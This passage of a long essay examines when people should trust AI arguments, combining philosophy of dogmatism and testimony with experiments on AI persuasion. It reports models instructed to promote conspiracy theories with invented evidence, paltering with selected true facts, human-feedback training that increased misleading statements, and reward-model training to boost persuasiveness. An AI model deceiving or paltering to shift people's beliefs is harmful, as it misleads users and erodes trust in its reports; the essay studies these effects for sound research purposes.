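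Fantl accepts the dogmatist's conclusion but limits where it applies. He agrees that evidence often destroys knowledge. If a large number of historians testified that George Washington was not the first American president, people who saw the testimony would stop knowing that he was. But he denies that an apparently flawless argument always destroys knowledge. Doug saw something that bears on where the car is, but an argument that readers can't assess may show them only that somebody is clever. Fantl and Harman can therefore agree about the parked car and disagree only about how often an unanswered argument is strong enough to destroy knowledge.

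The limit doesn't remove Kripke's worry about avoiding evidence. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, just before the historians speak, viewers still know who the first president was. Fantl's principle implies that they should change the channel at that point.

### How people treat unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), objects that dogmatism makes beliefs depend on the order in which people happen to receive evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist who believes the first one they consult will dismiss the second, even if they went to the first only because its office was closer.

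People rarely dismiss unwelcome evidence without looking at it. Kelly discusses a 1979 experiment in which people who believed that capital punishment deters murder and people who believed it doesn't saw the same mixed set of studies. Both sides became more confident in their views. They had examined the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and many of the flaws they found were real.

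Kelly thinks this kind of scrutiny can be reasonable, and explains why with two versions of a story in which Socrates argues that humans have immortal souls and his companion Cebes disagrees. In the first, Cebes declares the argument faulty simply because he thinks its conclusion is false. In the second, he suspects a fault for the same reason, but he looks harder than he otherwise would and finds that a word changes its meaning partway through. His prior belief prompted the search, but even a believer in immortal souls could accept the reason he found for rejecting the argument.

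Over time, people who look for faults mainly in unwelcome evidence accumulate evidence that favors what they already believed. Kelly concludes that anyone who learns about this tendency should become less confident in views they have held for a long time.

Kelly's advice is less helpful to someone who has looked hard for a flaw in an argument and found none, though he allows that people may sometimes reject such an argument anyway. Zeno's contemporaries were right to dismiss his proofs that nothing moves, although they probably lacked the mathematics to say what was wrong with them. Failing to find a flaw is a reason to take an argument seriously if someone usually catches bad arguments on the subject, but it means little if they seldom do, as Alexander found with ancient history.

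### The believer who refuses a sound correction

Discounting protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Suppose someone who believes the moon landings were staged learns that a rod held out the flag. They cannot answer the point and respond as Alexander would to a theory about the Bronze Age, agreeing that the explanation makes sense but keeping their belief rating at 80. If everyone in the debunking experiments had done this, hardly anyone would have given up their theory.

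Discounting GPT-4o's arguments from the start would have protected the participant who discussed chemtrails with it from the invented evidence, but discounting them only after the first conversation would have protected the participant's false belief from the correction. The philosopher Michael Veber answers the dogmatism paradox with the opposite policy, "following the argument wherever it leads". Under that policy, the participant would have accepted the invented evidence first and the correction later.

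Fantl can say that his principle does not permit the believer to ignore the correction, because it applies only to people who know they are right, and nobody can know something false. The believer only thinks they know, and so misapplies a true principle. In the précis, Fantl compares this to the rule that an empty gun is safe to shoot, which is true even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill a person by following it.

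This saves the principle but doesn't help the believer, who can't notice the mistake. People handle the danger of guns by checking the chamber, but Fantl resists an equivalent check for beliefs because he finds it absurd to think "this argument is misleading, and I'd better check whether it's misleading". In his view, someone who wants to check has stopped claiming to know. But a person who can't tell whether they know something or only think they do has good reason to stop claiming to know it. Fantl acknowledges that his book is an incomplete guide because it includes little about how people can tell when they know something.

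### Ways to answer the objection

A defender of discounting can reply that the policy works better when most people already hold true beliefs. In a hypothetical town, 90 of 100 residents hold a true belief and 10 hold a false one. An AI argues against whatever each resident believes, and nobody can refute it. If everyone accepts its arguments, only 10 residents end up with the true belief, but if everyone rejects them, 90 do. If the AI instead argues only for the truth, all 100 end up with the true belief by accepting its arguments, and 90 still hold it if everyone rejects them.

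The debunking experiments recruited people with false beliefs and had the AI argue mostly for the truth, which are the conditions under which discounting arguments you cannot refute works worst. Their results therefore don't test the policy in general. But this doesn't help an individual decide whether to discount an argument, because people with false beliefs also think they are right. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* similarly argues that shutting out opposing views may be a person's best defense where misinformation is systematic, but many conspiracy believers think they are in that situation.

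A stronger reply is that people should also apply the policy to the arguments that gave them their beliefs. Alexander, for example, did not keep believing Velikovsky just because he had read him first. Similarly, someone may doubt the moon landings because of a video they couldn't refute. If they are bad at telling true arguments from false ones on this subject, they should give the video as little weight as the AI's rebuttal.

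Discounting would therefore weaken many conspiracy beliefs if people applied it consistently, but that is hard to do. As Kelly observes, the reasons people give for an old belief often differ from the ones that first persuaded them, and the belief has influenced which evidence they have collected since. A believer who sincerely reviews their grounds may find years of apparent confirmation and forget the video that convinced them.

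Alexander's solution is to defer to experts. A believer who did this would give up the moon-landing theory without having to judge any argument about flags. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who adopt half of his policy, rejecting arguments they can't assess while keeping whatever they already believed. People who defer to experts can still use the AI to find out what experts have concluded, which they can usually confirm elsewhere more easily than they can judge the technical argument behind it.

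Deferring to experts works well where they agree and the person trusts them. But many conspiracy theories include the claim that the experts are lying, so believers would have to give up part of the theory before they could defer to them. Deference also gives no clear answer where experts disagree, as they do about the origin of COVID-19, or where the answer depends partly on values, as with the minimum wage.

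On questions like these, a person who discounts unrefuted arguments may just keep the opinion they started with. Stoutenburg thinks Fantl's work forces a choice between dogmatism and skepticism about whether people know such things. Alexander's experience favors skepticism. If people can't tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject, an AI's argument shouldn't move them far, but they also have little reason to be confident in the opinion they already hold.

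## The case for trusting the source only under conditions

Alexander's decision to believe professors of archaeology is a judgment about a source, and conditional trust means judging AI in the same way. Neither how convincing an argument feels nor a general rule for or against AI is enough to decide how far a person should change their mind.

A valid proof is valid whoever writes it down, but the source of an argument matters in practice because readers often can't check every claim in it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes claims that outsiders can check from claims that only specialists can check, and points out that experts' arguments contain many of the second kind. For example, anyone can see the rod along the top of the flag in a photograph of the moon landing, but most people have to take someone's word for how cloth moves in a vacuum. Accepting an AI's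 argument therefore usually means accepting testimony, the philosophers' term for what people learn from being told.

### When a hearer may believe a speaker

Philosophers disagree about whether people need a reason to believe what a speaker tells them. Reductionists think they do, and that the reason can't itself rest on testimony. Non-reductionists think people may believe a speaker unless they have a reason to doubt them.

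*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a problem case for each view. A traveler in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger, which is a problem for reductionism. The problem case for non-reductionism is a person who sees aliens drop a notebook that reports, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be irrational.

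The dispute matters less once the hearer learns something specific about the speaker. In an example of Goldman's, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. The driver may believe the descriptions at first, but not after seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Reductionists and non-reductionists can agree about that, and they can also agree that a voter who learns that a campaign told a chatbot what to argue has a reason to doubt the chatbot.

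Reliability also varies by subject. People are usually reliable about what music they like and often less so about politics, so many philosophers think hearers should judge how reliable a speaker is on a particular topic and occasion. For the same reason, the question of whether "AI" is trustworthy is too broad.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of this evidence is weaker when the expert is a language model, which can give quick, smooth replies for either side. A novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection, but Goldman warns that such replies are a poor sign of expertise because a well-coached witness can give them too.

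Agreement among sources can also mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their number adds nothing to the guru's credibility. Likewise, someone who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another may learn little if both were trained on the same texts.

### How people vet speakers

People already judge sources in roughly this way. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation by checking both the speaker and the content. A reliable speaker has accurate information (competence) and intends to share it (benevolence). Both can change with the circumstances. In one example, people can trust Joan about Japanese prints, but "less so when she is selling one herself", because she then has a reason to mislead, even though she knows just as much.

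Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, later argued that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. In an early 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that people compare a new claim with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they tend to reject the claim unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. They also consider the speaker's incentives, so a poker player ignores an opponent's advice to fold, even if the opponent is his brother.

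Mercier thinks people more often trust too little than too much. For example, when people estimate the length of the Nile and then see an equally well-informed person's estimate, they move only about a third of the way toward it, although moving halfway would make sense.

He was not worried about AI persuasion, mainly because he thought few people would pay attention to AI-written arguments, though he said he knew little about language models. Later experiments support part of this view. Velez and colleagues found little effect when a chatbot slipped political arguments into everyday chats, but the debunking and bunking studies found large effects on people who did pay attention.

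Vigilance also depends on cues that AI can make unreliable. A person's helpful, careful manner is some evidence of trustworthiness, because people who mislead their acquaintances risk their reputation. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that training a model to suit readers' preferences gives it this manner without that risk. This would help explain why participants in the first bunking experiment thought the model promoting conspiracy theories was about as unbiased as the one debunking them. If so, people can't judge a model's trustworthiness by its manner and need other facts about it.

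### Truthfulness standards for AI

One such fact is whether anything holds the model to the truth. In *Truthful AI*, written when GPT-3 was a leading model, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed public standards for AI truthfulness. Their case starts from the main drawback of discounting what an AI says: people who can't tell its true statements from its false ones can avoid the falsehoods only by disbelieving the truths as well. If AI systems reliably avoided falsehoods, people could believe them without judging each statement.

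Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is stating only what one believes, from truthfulness, which is stating only what is true. They prefer a standard of truthfulness, partly because it is unclear what an AI system believes. An honesty standard could also backfire. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for making a certain false claim, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the claim.

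No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard covers only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Developers would be responsible for building careless systems, and whoever instructed a system would be responsible for falsehoods their instructions caused. Certification bodies would test systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements.

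Outside testing matters because one user's experience may not be representative. A system that talks privately with millions of people could deceive those who know least about a subject and tell the truth to those who would notice a lie. But Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture the testing bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. They therefore want the rules to target only flagrant falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement.

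Later work has extended these ideas, but models still fall short of them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, base trust on three properties:

- The system has demonstrated competence in the field in question.
- It behaves well as a source, for example by admitting the limits of its knowledge.
- Its claims are falsifiable, so it can show the evidence for a conclusion and state what would overturn it.

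Marchal and colleagues describe the honesty of leading models as "somewhat limited and brittle". They add that a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be a plausible story rather than a faithful record. So a user in 2026 can't assume that a chatbot is highly truthful just because its developer aims for that.

### The conditions and two cases

These ideas suggest four conditions for updating on an AI's argument:

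1. Nobody with a stake in the answer chose which side the model would argue.
2. Something holds the model to accurate claims, such as its training, its instructions or a company that must answer for falsehoods.
3. The model has a good record on questions of the same kind whose answers are known.
4. The person can confirm the main claims without the model's help.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and one can partly make up for another. Someone who confirms every step of an argument doesn't need to trust its source, but few people have time for that. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that an interface that requires constant checking burdens its users, while one that merely signals that its answers have sources may falsely reassure them. In practice, people will check a few important claims and rely on the other conditions for the rest.

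Suppose a parent opens a general-purpose chatbot in its developer's own app and asks whether the measles vaccine is safe. As far as the parent can tell, nobody has chosen the answer beforehand. The developer would suffer if its product gave dangerous medical advice, and researchers routinely test models on medical questions with known answers. The parent can also compare the reply with a doctor's advice or a health agency's website. If the reply is that the vaccine is safe for nearly all children, with the exceptions listed, the parent should believe it about as firmly as a good medical reference book. But if the parent asks for the best evidence that the vaccine is dangerous, the question determines which side the model argues.

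Now suppose a candidate who opposes vaccine requirements puts the same model on a campaign website, with instructions to win voters over. Like Joan when she is selling a print, the model has the same information as before, but the campaign has chosen which side it argues. Voters don't know whether the campaign also told it to be accurate, and it earned its good record under different instructions. They can still check individual claims and accept the ones that prove accurate. But the model would argue against the requirements whatever the evidence showed, so its conclusion deserves little weight.

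The same applies to a chatbot from a campaign that supports the requirement, even though the vaccine is safe. Voters have better grounds for believing it is safe, such as the agreement of medical experts. Whether the state should require vaccination is also partly a moral question, and philosophers are less sure that people can settle moral questions by taking someone's word.

The debunking experiments are an awkward case for conditional trust, because the researchers chose the model's side there too. If the only condition for trusting a model were that no one had chosen its side, a person who believes the moon landings were staged should hold back from accepting a sound correction. A defender of conditional trust can reply that this person can confirm the model's explanation of the flag by looking up the photographs. A participant who read invented evidence about chemtrails would not have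 found confirmation. Conditional trust can therefore separate these two cases, but only if people check before they change their minds.

### Objections

Users usually can't see the instructions that a company or campaign has given a chatbot, so they may not know who chose its side. But they can often see whose website or app they are using and ask what its owner wants them to believe. Under conditional trust, users who can't tell should withhold their trust. Marchal and colleagues propose secure credentials that would identify an AI agent's owner or developer and show that the agent has permission to act, though they acknowledge that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. The credentials also wouldn't necessarily reveal what the owner or developer had told the agent to argue.

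Disclosure helps only if people respond to it sensibly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests whether they do by warning some participants that models can be prompted to persuade and telling others which side the model was told to argue.

A source can also get every fact right and still mislead through what it emphasizes, which is called paltering. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose doesn't rule this out, because they think a ban on misleading people with true statements would be too vague to enforce at first, though they would like AI systems to avoid it. They suggest instead that users ask a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would consider the statement misleading. If so, a truthful system would have to admit it. This does little to protect users who don't suspect anything, or those talking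 to a campaign's chatbot, which may not be truthful. The bunking experiment that allowed only accurate claims is direct evidence on how serious the problem is.

The condition about track records has a different problem, because a model may do well on easy, settled questions and badly on the harder ones where people most want help. A defender can answer that only a record on similar questions counts, and that some hard questions can eventually be checked. Anyone can score a forecast, for example, once the outcome is known. To find out whether a good record carries over, researchers would have to compare a model's accuracy on settled questions with its accuracy on open questions that events later resolve.

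*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) provides a test of whether people use a source's track record, because its participants deal repeatedly with truthful or deceptive persuaders on quiz and forecasting questions.

Judging a source's record can take expertise, since a novice may not know which questions are similar or which test results are meaningful. Certification bodies could judge the record instead, but then people would have to decide whether to trust the certifiers, and those who already distrust experts may not.

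## Whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth

To learn whether people would resist a falsehood that an AI argues as skillfully as the truth, researchers need to have the same model argue for both true and false claims, then compare how far people move. The difference is called the truth advantage. If it is large, false arguments usually fail and people can put some weight on their reaction to an argument. If it is close to zero, they can learn very little from their reaction, as Alexander found with ancient history.

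Costello, Pelrine and colleagues made this comparison for conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 Americans.

### Why the participants were unsure

In the first three studies, each participant described a theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing it and for doubting it. A language model screened the answers, and anyone who sounded convinced or dismissive had to try again. The researchers kept only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. Half of them talked with a model that argued for the theory, and half with one that argued against it.

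When participants start near the middle of the scale, both models have about the same room to shift their beliefs. Someone who starts at 80 can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20, so among committed believers debunking would look stronger than bunking even if people were indifferent to the truth.

But people are often unsure about a theory because they know little about it, so they have few facts to check a false claim against. The studies therefore leave open whether an AI could create doubt in someone who is sure the moon landings happened. They also don't test whether it could strengthen the belief of someone already convinced of a theory.

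A fact-check judged 91 percent of the participants' theories false. Participants who came to believe more strongly in one of the other 9 percent may have moved toward the truth.

### GPT-4o with and without a truth constraint

The first three studies all used GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. In Study 3 they used the standard version again but added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments whichever side the model argued for.

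The average changes in belief, in points out of 100, were these:

| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | Fall minus rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |

The last column roughly measures the truth advantage. In the first two studies it is small and changes sign, so a model that was allowed to lie was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against the truth. OpenAI's standard safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this. In Study 2, the promoting model's claims were much less accurate than the debunking model's, but people did not judge it less favorably for that.

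With the truth constraint, promotion had less than half its earlier effect, while debunking stayed almost as strong. The added instruction is the likely cause, since the model and the kind of participant were the same as in Study 2. It may have weakened the arguments for the theories or made the model less likely to argue for them at all.

### How much of the drop came from refusals

An earlier version of the paper covers only these three studies and puts the rise in Study 3 at 4.8 points. It reports that GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in about 85 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of the others and found that GPT-4o had often opened in favor of the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these failed attempts, at least as much as in an ordinary debunking chat.

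The average of 4.8 therefore combines two kinds of conversation. If 14.6 percent of them lowered belief by 14.4 points, the other 85.4 percent must have raised it by about 8 points on average (0.854 × 8.1 − 0.146 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8). On that estimate, roughly half of the drop from Study 2 came from weaker arguments and half from conversations in which the model refused or changed sides.

The earlier version also includes a fairer comparison, limited to theories that GPT-4o was willing to argue both for and against. Promotion was still weaker than debunking, but only by 3.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1). This is weak evidence that accurate arguments for true conclusions persuade better than accurate arguments for false ones. The comparison may also understate the difference, since the theories GPT-4o wouldn't promote were probably the hardest to argue for.

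### Misleading people with true statements

A rise of several points still needs explaining when the model mostly stuck to accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute it to paltering.

Someone could argue against the moon landings using only accurate statements. The United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon. NASA appears to have erased and reused the tapes that held the original signal from Apollo 11. Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. A fact-checker checking each statement separately would pass them all. But the argument leaves out that other recordings of the broadcast survive, that laboratories in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back, and that reflectors they left behind still return laser light to Earth.

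NASA reused many tapes and could easily have reused these after a real landing. The likelihood ratio for the erased tapes is therefore close to 1, and their erasure barely supports the theory. It seems like evidence mainly because the reader has just been offered a cover-up as the explanation.

Relevant facts can also mislead when one side selects them. Suppose that 20 independent facts bear on a theory that a reader thinks is 10 percent likely. Four each double the odds that the theory is true, and the other sixteen each halve them. A reader who sees only the four will multiply the odds by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, and end up 64 percent sure. A reader who sees all twenty will divide the odds by 4,096 and put the probability at about 1 in 37,000. Both readers reasoned correctly from true statements, but the first treated the selected facts as if they were all the evidence.

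The earlier version of the paper has some direct evidence that promotion can work without many false claims. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. But these conversations weren't randomly selected, and some may have been about the minority of theories that aren't false, which are easier to argue for accurately.

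Models can also palter without being asked to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how an AI assistant's misleading statements affected users' decisions in a marketplace task, before and after the model was trained on human feedback, which rewards replies that people like. Before this training, paltering and unverified claims did about the same harm. Afterward, paltering was the most damaging technique studied, and its estimated harm had nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's measure of how well users did.

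### Newer models

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran Study 4 to see whether the results were specific to GPT-4o. They tested four newer models with standard safeguards and again allowed them to lie. Arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage across these models either.

GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. This is good news about the model, but it doesn't show that people can resist false arguments from GPT-5.2, because the participants seldom received any. The model's refusal protected them, and people who talk to a more compliant model don't have that protection.

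### Where truth had an advantage

Debunking a theory produced more very large changes in belief than promoting one did, even where the average changes were about equal. One possible reason is that a single fact can sometimes refute a theory, while hints of a cover-up usually make it only somewhat more plausible. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, but say this needs more research.

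The researchers can't tell from their own studies how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because they corrected those beliefs straight away. In the first three studies, everyone in the promoting group read a notice that the AI might have given them false information, and answered questions to show they had understood it. They then talked with a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and the first model's instructions. Its task was to identify the false claims and rebut each one in detail.

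After this corrective conversation, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study, as happened with the participant who discussed chemtrails. So counterevidence could still persuade people after a model had promoted the theory to them.

However, the conditions for the correction were nearly ideal. It came within minutes, from an AI that had a complete record of what the participant had read, and after the notice had already discredited the first model. Outside an experiment, people may never find out that they were misled. Everyone in the promoting group also received both the notice and the conversation, so the studies can't separate their effects. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because the researchers had just told them that they had been misled.

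Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to tell others. The researchers asked participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while promotion had little effect. A rise of 12 points leaves a typical participant only slightly more inclined to believe the theory than not, and perhaps few people want to publicly defend something they only half believe. If real posts follow the same pattern, chatbots that argue on both sides would spread corrections more than conspiracy theories, even though both sides change private beliefs equally. But nobody published these posts, and people may take more or fewer risks with a real audience.

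The participants' ratings of the AI are harder to interpret because they varied across studies. In the first two studies, people rated the promoting model as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking model, and their general trust in AI rose more after talking to it, but these advantages were smaller in Study 3. According to the paper's abstract, the ratings favored the promoting model, but a pooled analysis of all four studies favors the debunking model. The results therefore don't show that people generally prefer an AI that misleads them, though such an AI can earn high ratings.

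### People who are already confident

Quiz experiments use questions with known answers, and they can include the confident people whom the conspiracy studies left out. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

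People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. People whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade got 82.4 percent right when it argued for right answers and 55.1 percent when it argued for wrong ones. By this measure, Claude was slightly more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, than when it argued for right ones, which raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

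But a deceptive persuader had more answers to change than a truthful one. Without a persuader, people got 29.8 percent of the questions wrong, which a truthful persuader could correct, and 70.2 percent right, which a deceptive one could reverse. Claude in effect corrected about 41 percent of the wrong answers and reversed about 22 percent of the right ones. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued against it, or about 34 percent of the wrong answers and 23 percent of the right ones. The raw points are the better measure of how much damage a deceptive model can do. The shares come closer to measuring a truth advantage, and they show that people who were wrong were easier to persuade than people who were right.

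Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this advantage depends on how sure people are. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for.

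To isolate the effect of truth, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record did not indicate whether it was right. The model persuaded people 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong. The estimated advantage of being right was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50 percent confident and about 17 points for those who had been 90 percent confident.

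Most of that difference came from people whose first answer was correct. Here are the estimated shares whom the model persuaded to switch:

| Participant's first answer | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, so the model argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Incorrect, so the model argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

These estimates fit the conspiracy studies well. A confidence of 0 on the quiz scale, meaning no idea which answer is right, corresponds to a rating of 50 for a conspiracy theory. Ratings between 25 and 75 correspond to a confidence of 50 or less, and in that range Jones and colleagues would expect hardly any truth advantage. The near-equal results for GPT-4o may therefore hold only for people who are unsure. But the pattern with confidence comes from an exploratory analysis, and a physics puzzle matters less to most people than a belief about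 their government.

Confident people probably do better because they more often know something that conflicts with a false argument, and a conversation gives them the chance to bring it up. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that named an answer, the truth advantage disappeared. The model also sometimes gave up the false answer it was defending. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, but GPT-4.5 had to tell some participants it was day 5, and it gave up this position in 54 percent of those conversations. Across all the experiments, models abandoned a false position in 8 percent of conversations and a true one in only one of 1,467.

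This source of protection may be shrinking. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which a false answer was hardest to defend, but probably also because it follows instructions more closely. Human advisers in the same experiment persuaded 65 percent of people when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78 percent and 63 percent, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between the human and AI gaps wasn't significant either, but the results are consistent with skilled persuaders depending less on being right.

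Jones and colleagues also caution that the true answer to these questions is the one the models would give if asked directly, so the models may argue better for answers that their training favors, whether or not those answers are true. If so, the advantage would disappear on subjects where the training data are wrong or a developer has deliberately biased the model.

The models in the quizzes were free to lie, and when they argued for a wrong answer, 94 percent of the conversations contained a false statement. Persuaders of either kind paltered, misleading people without any false statement, in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Models may therefore palter mainly when something stops them from lying. Paltering is also harder to detect than lying, since the researchers who coded the conversations agreed less often about which statements were misleading than about any other feature.

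### Consequences for the three positions

These results count most against the broad version of trust, which requires people to respond rationally to evidence. People who were unsure about a theory responded just as strongly when GPT-4o was free to invent its evidence. Their habit of taking in specific, relevant claims helped them in the debunking chats but hurt them in the chats that promoted a theory.

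The narrow version of the claim still holds, because it depends on the model's facts being accurate, not on readers noticing errors. Defenders can also point out that debunking remained strong when the model was required to be truthful, and that knowledgeable people have some defense against an AI's arguments.

Jones and colleagues' results support discounting more than any other way of resisting AI arguments, because being persuaded was only weak evidence that the AI was right. The pooled likelihood ratio is 81/71, or about 1.14, so someone who started at even odds that the AI was right should move only to 53 percent after being persuaded. For people who were 90 percent confident in their own answer, the ratio is 77/60, or about 1.3, which is still weak. A model that answers questions normally is right far more often than one that has to defend a wrong answer half the time. That is a reason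 to trust it more at the outset, but not to treat being persuaded as stronger evidence.

The quizzes offer less support for discounting an argument because you feel sure of your own view. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence, 45 percent were wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so the share would be lower for everyday beliefs. But the model persuaded about three in four of the people who were confident and mistaken to switch to the right answer, and they would have stayed wrong if they had ignored it.

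The evidence supports making trust in a model conditional on something holding it to accurate claims. One added instruction removed more than half of the effect of promotion while barely weakening debunking, but this defense works only if whoever writes the instructions chooses to include it. Accuracy also isn't enough, because even with the instruction, belief in mostly false theories rose when the researchers had the model argue for them. A political campaign can likewise choose which side a model argues while keeping to accurate claims.

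The condition about track records holds up less well. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model argue against a correct answer that participants were about 95 percent sure of. Some participants had seen the right answer after each of four earlier conversations. The model persuaded 67 percent of them if it had been right all four times, and 21 percent if it had been wrong all four times. People did use the record, but a good record made them easier to mislead once the model's instructions changed.

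Participants who never saw the right answers didn't learn which model to trust. A model that had been wrong four times persuaded 48 percent of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 38 percent, a difference that could be chance. In the paid quiz, however, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question over ten questions, while its success with right answers barely changed. After people had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Quiz participants were earning money for accuracy and had more conversations in which to catch the model's errors, which may explain why their results differed. But they could catch errors only on questions they already knew something about, and Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult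 chatbots about things they don't know.

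## Political persuasion: what moves people and how long it lasts

Many political questions, unlike quiz questions, have no answer to look up, but researchers can still check the factual claims a model makes while it argues. Two papers published together in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, did this on a large scale.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reports experiments in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The accepted manuscript reports 76,977 participants, a figure since corrected, and more than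 91,000 persuasive conversations. A model with web access then scored the accuracy of the 466,769 checkable claims in those conversations, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

### What makes a model persuasive

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others had it tell stories, present a policy in terms of the listener's own values (moral reframing), or ask questions and listen sympathetically (deep canvassing, a door-to-door technique). Another told it to focus on facts and evidence.

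Instructing the model to use facts worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. The next-best instruction moved people 1.4 points more than the basic one, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of this. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

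However, they did not vary the number of claims by itself. A model that concentrates on facts may also sound more expert or stay closer to the issue. In *Just the Facts*, debunking replies with a third fewer claims reduced belief at least as much as the standard ones. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to argue with information made it less persuasive. More claims probably help in many political conversations, but which claims a model makes must matter too.

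Conversations were also more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points further. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This is consistent with the imprecise estimate of 79 percent for debunking. In smaller studies, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

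### Training for persuasion and the loss of accuracy

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training makes it 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had post-trained differently, but that are thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

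Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. An earlier preprint of the paper reports a gain of about that size for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method raised the effect of models that large companies had already trained extensively by only 0.6 points on average.

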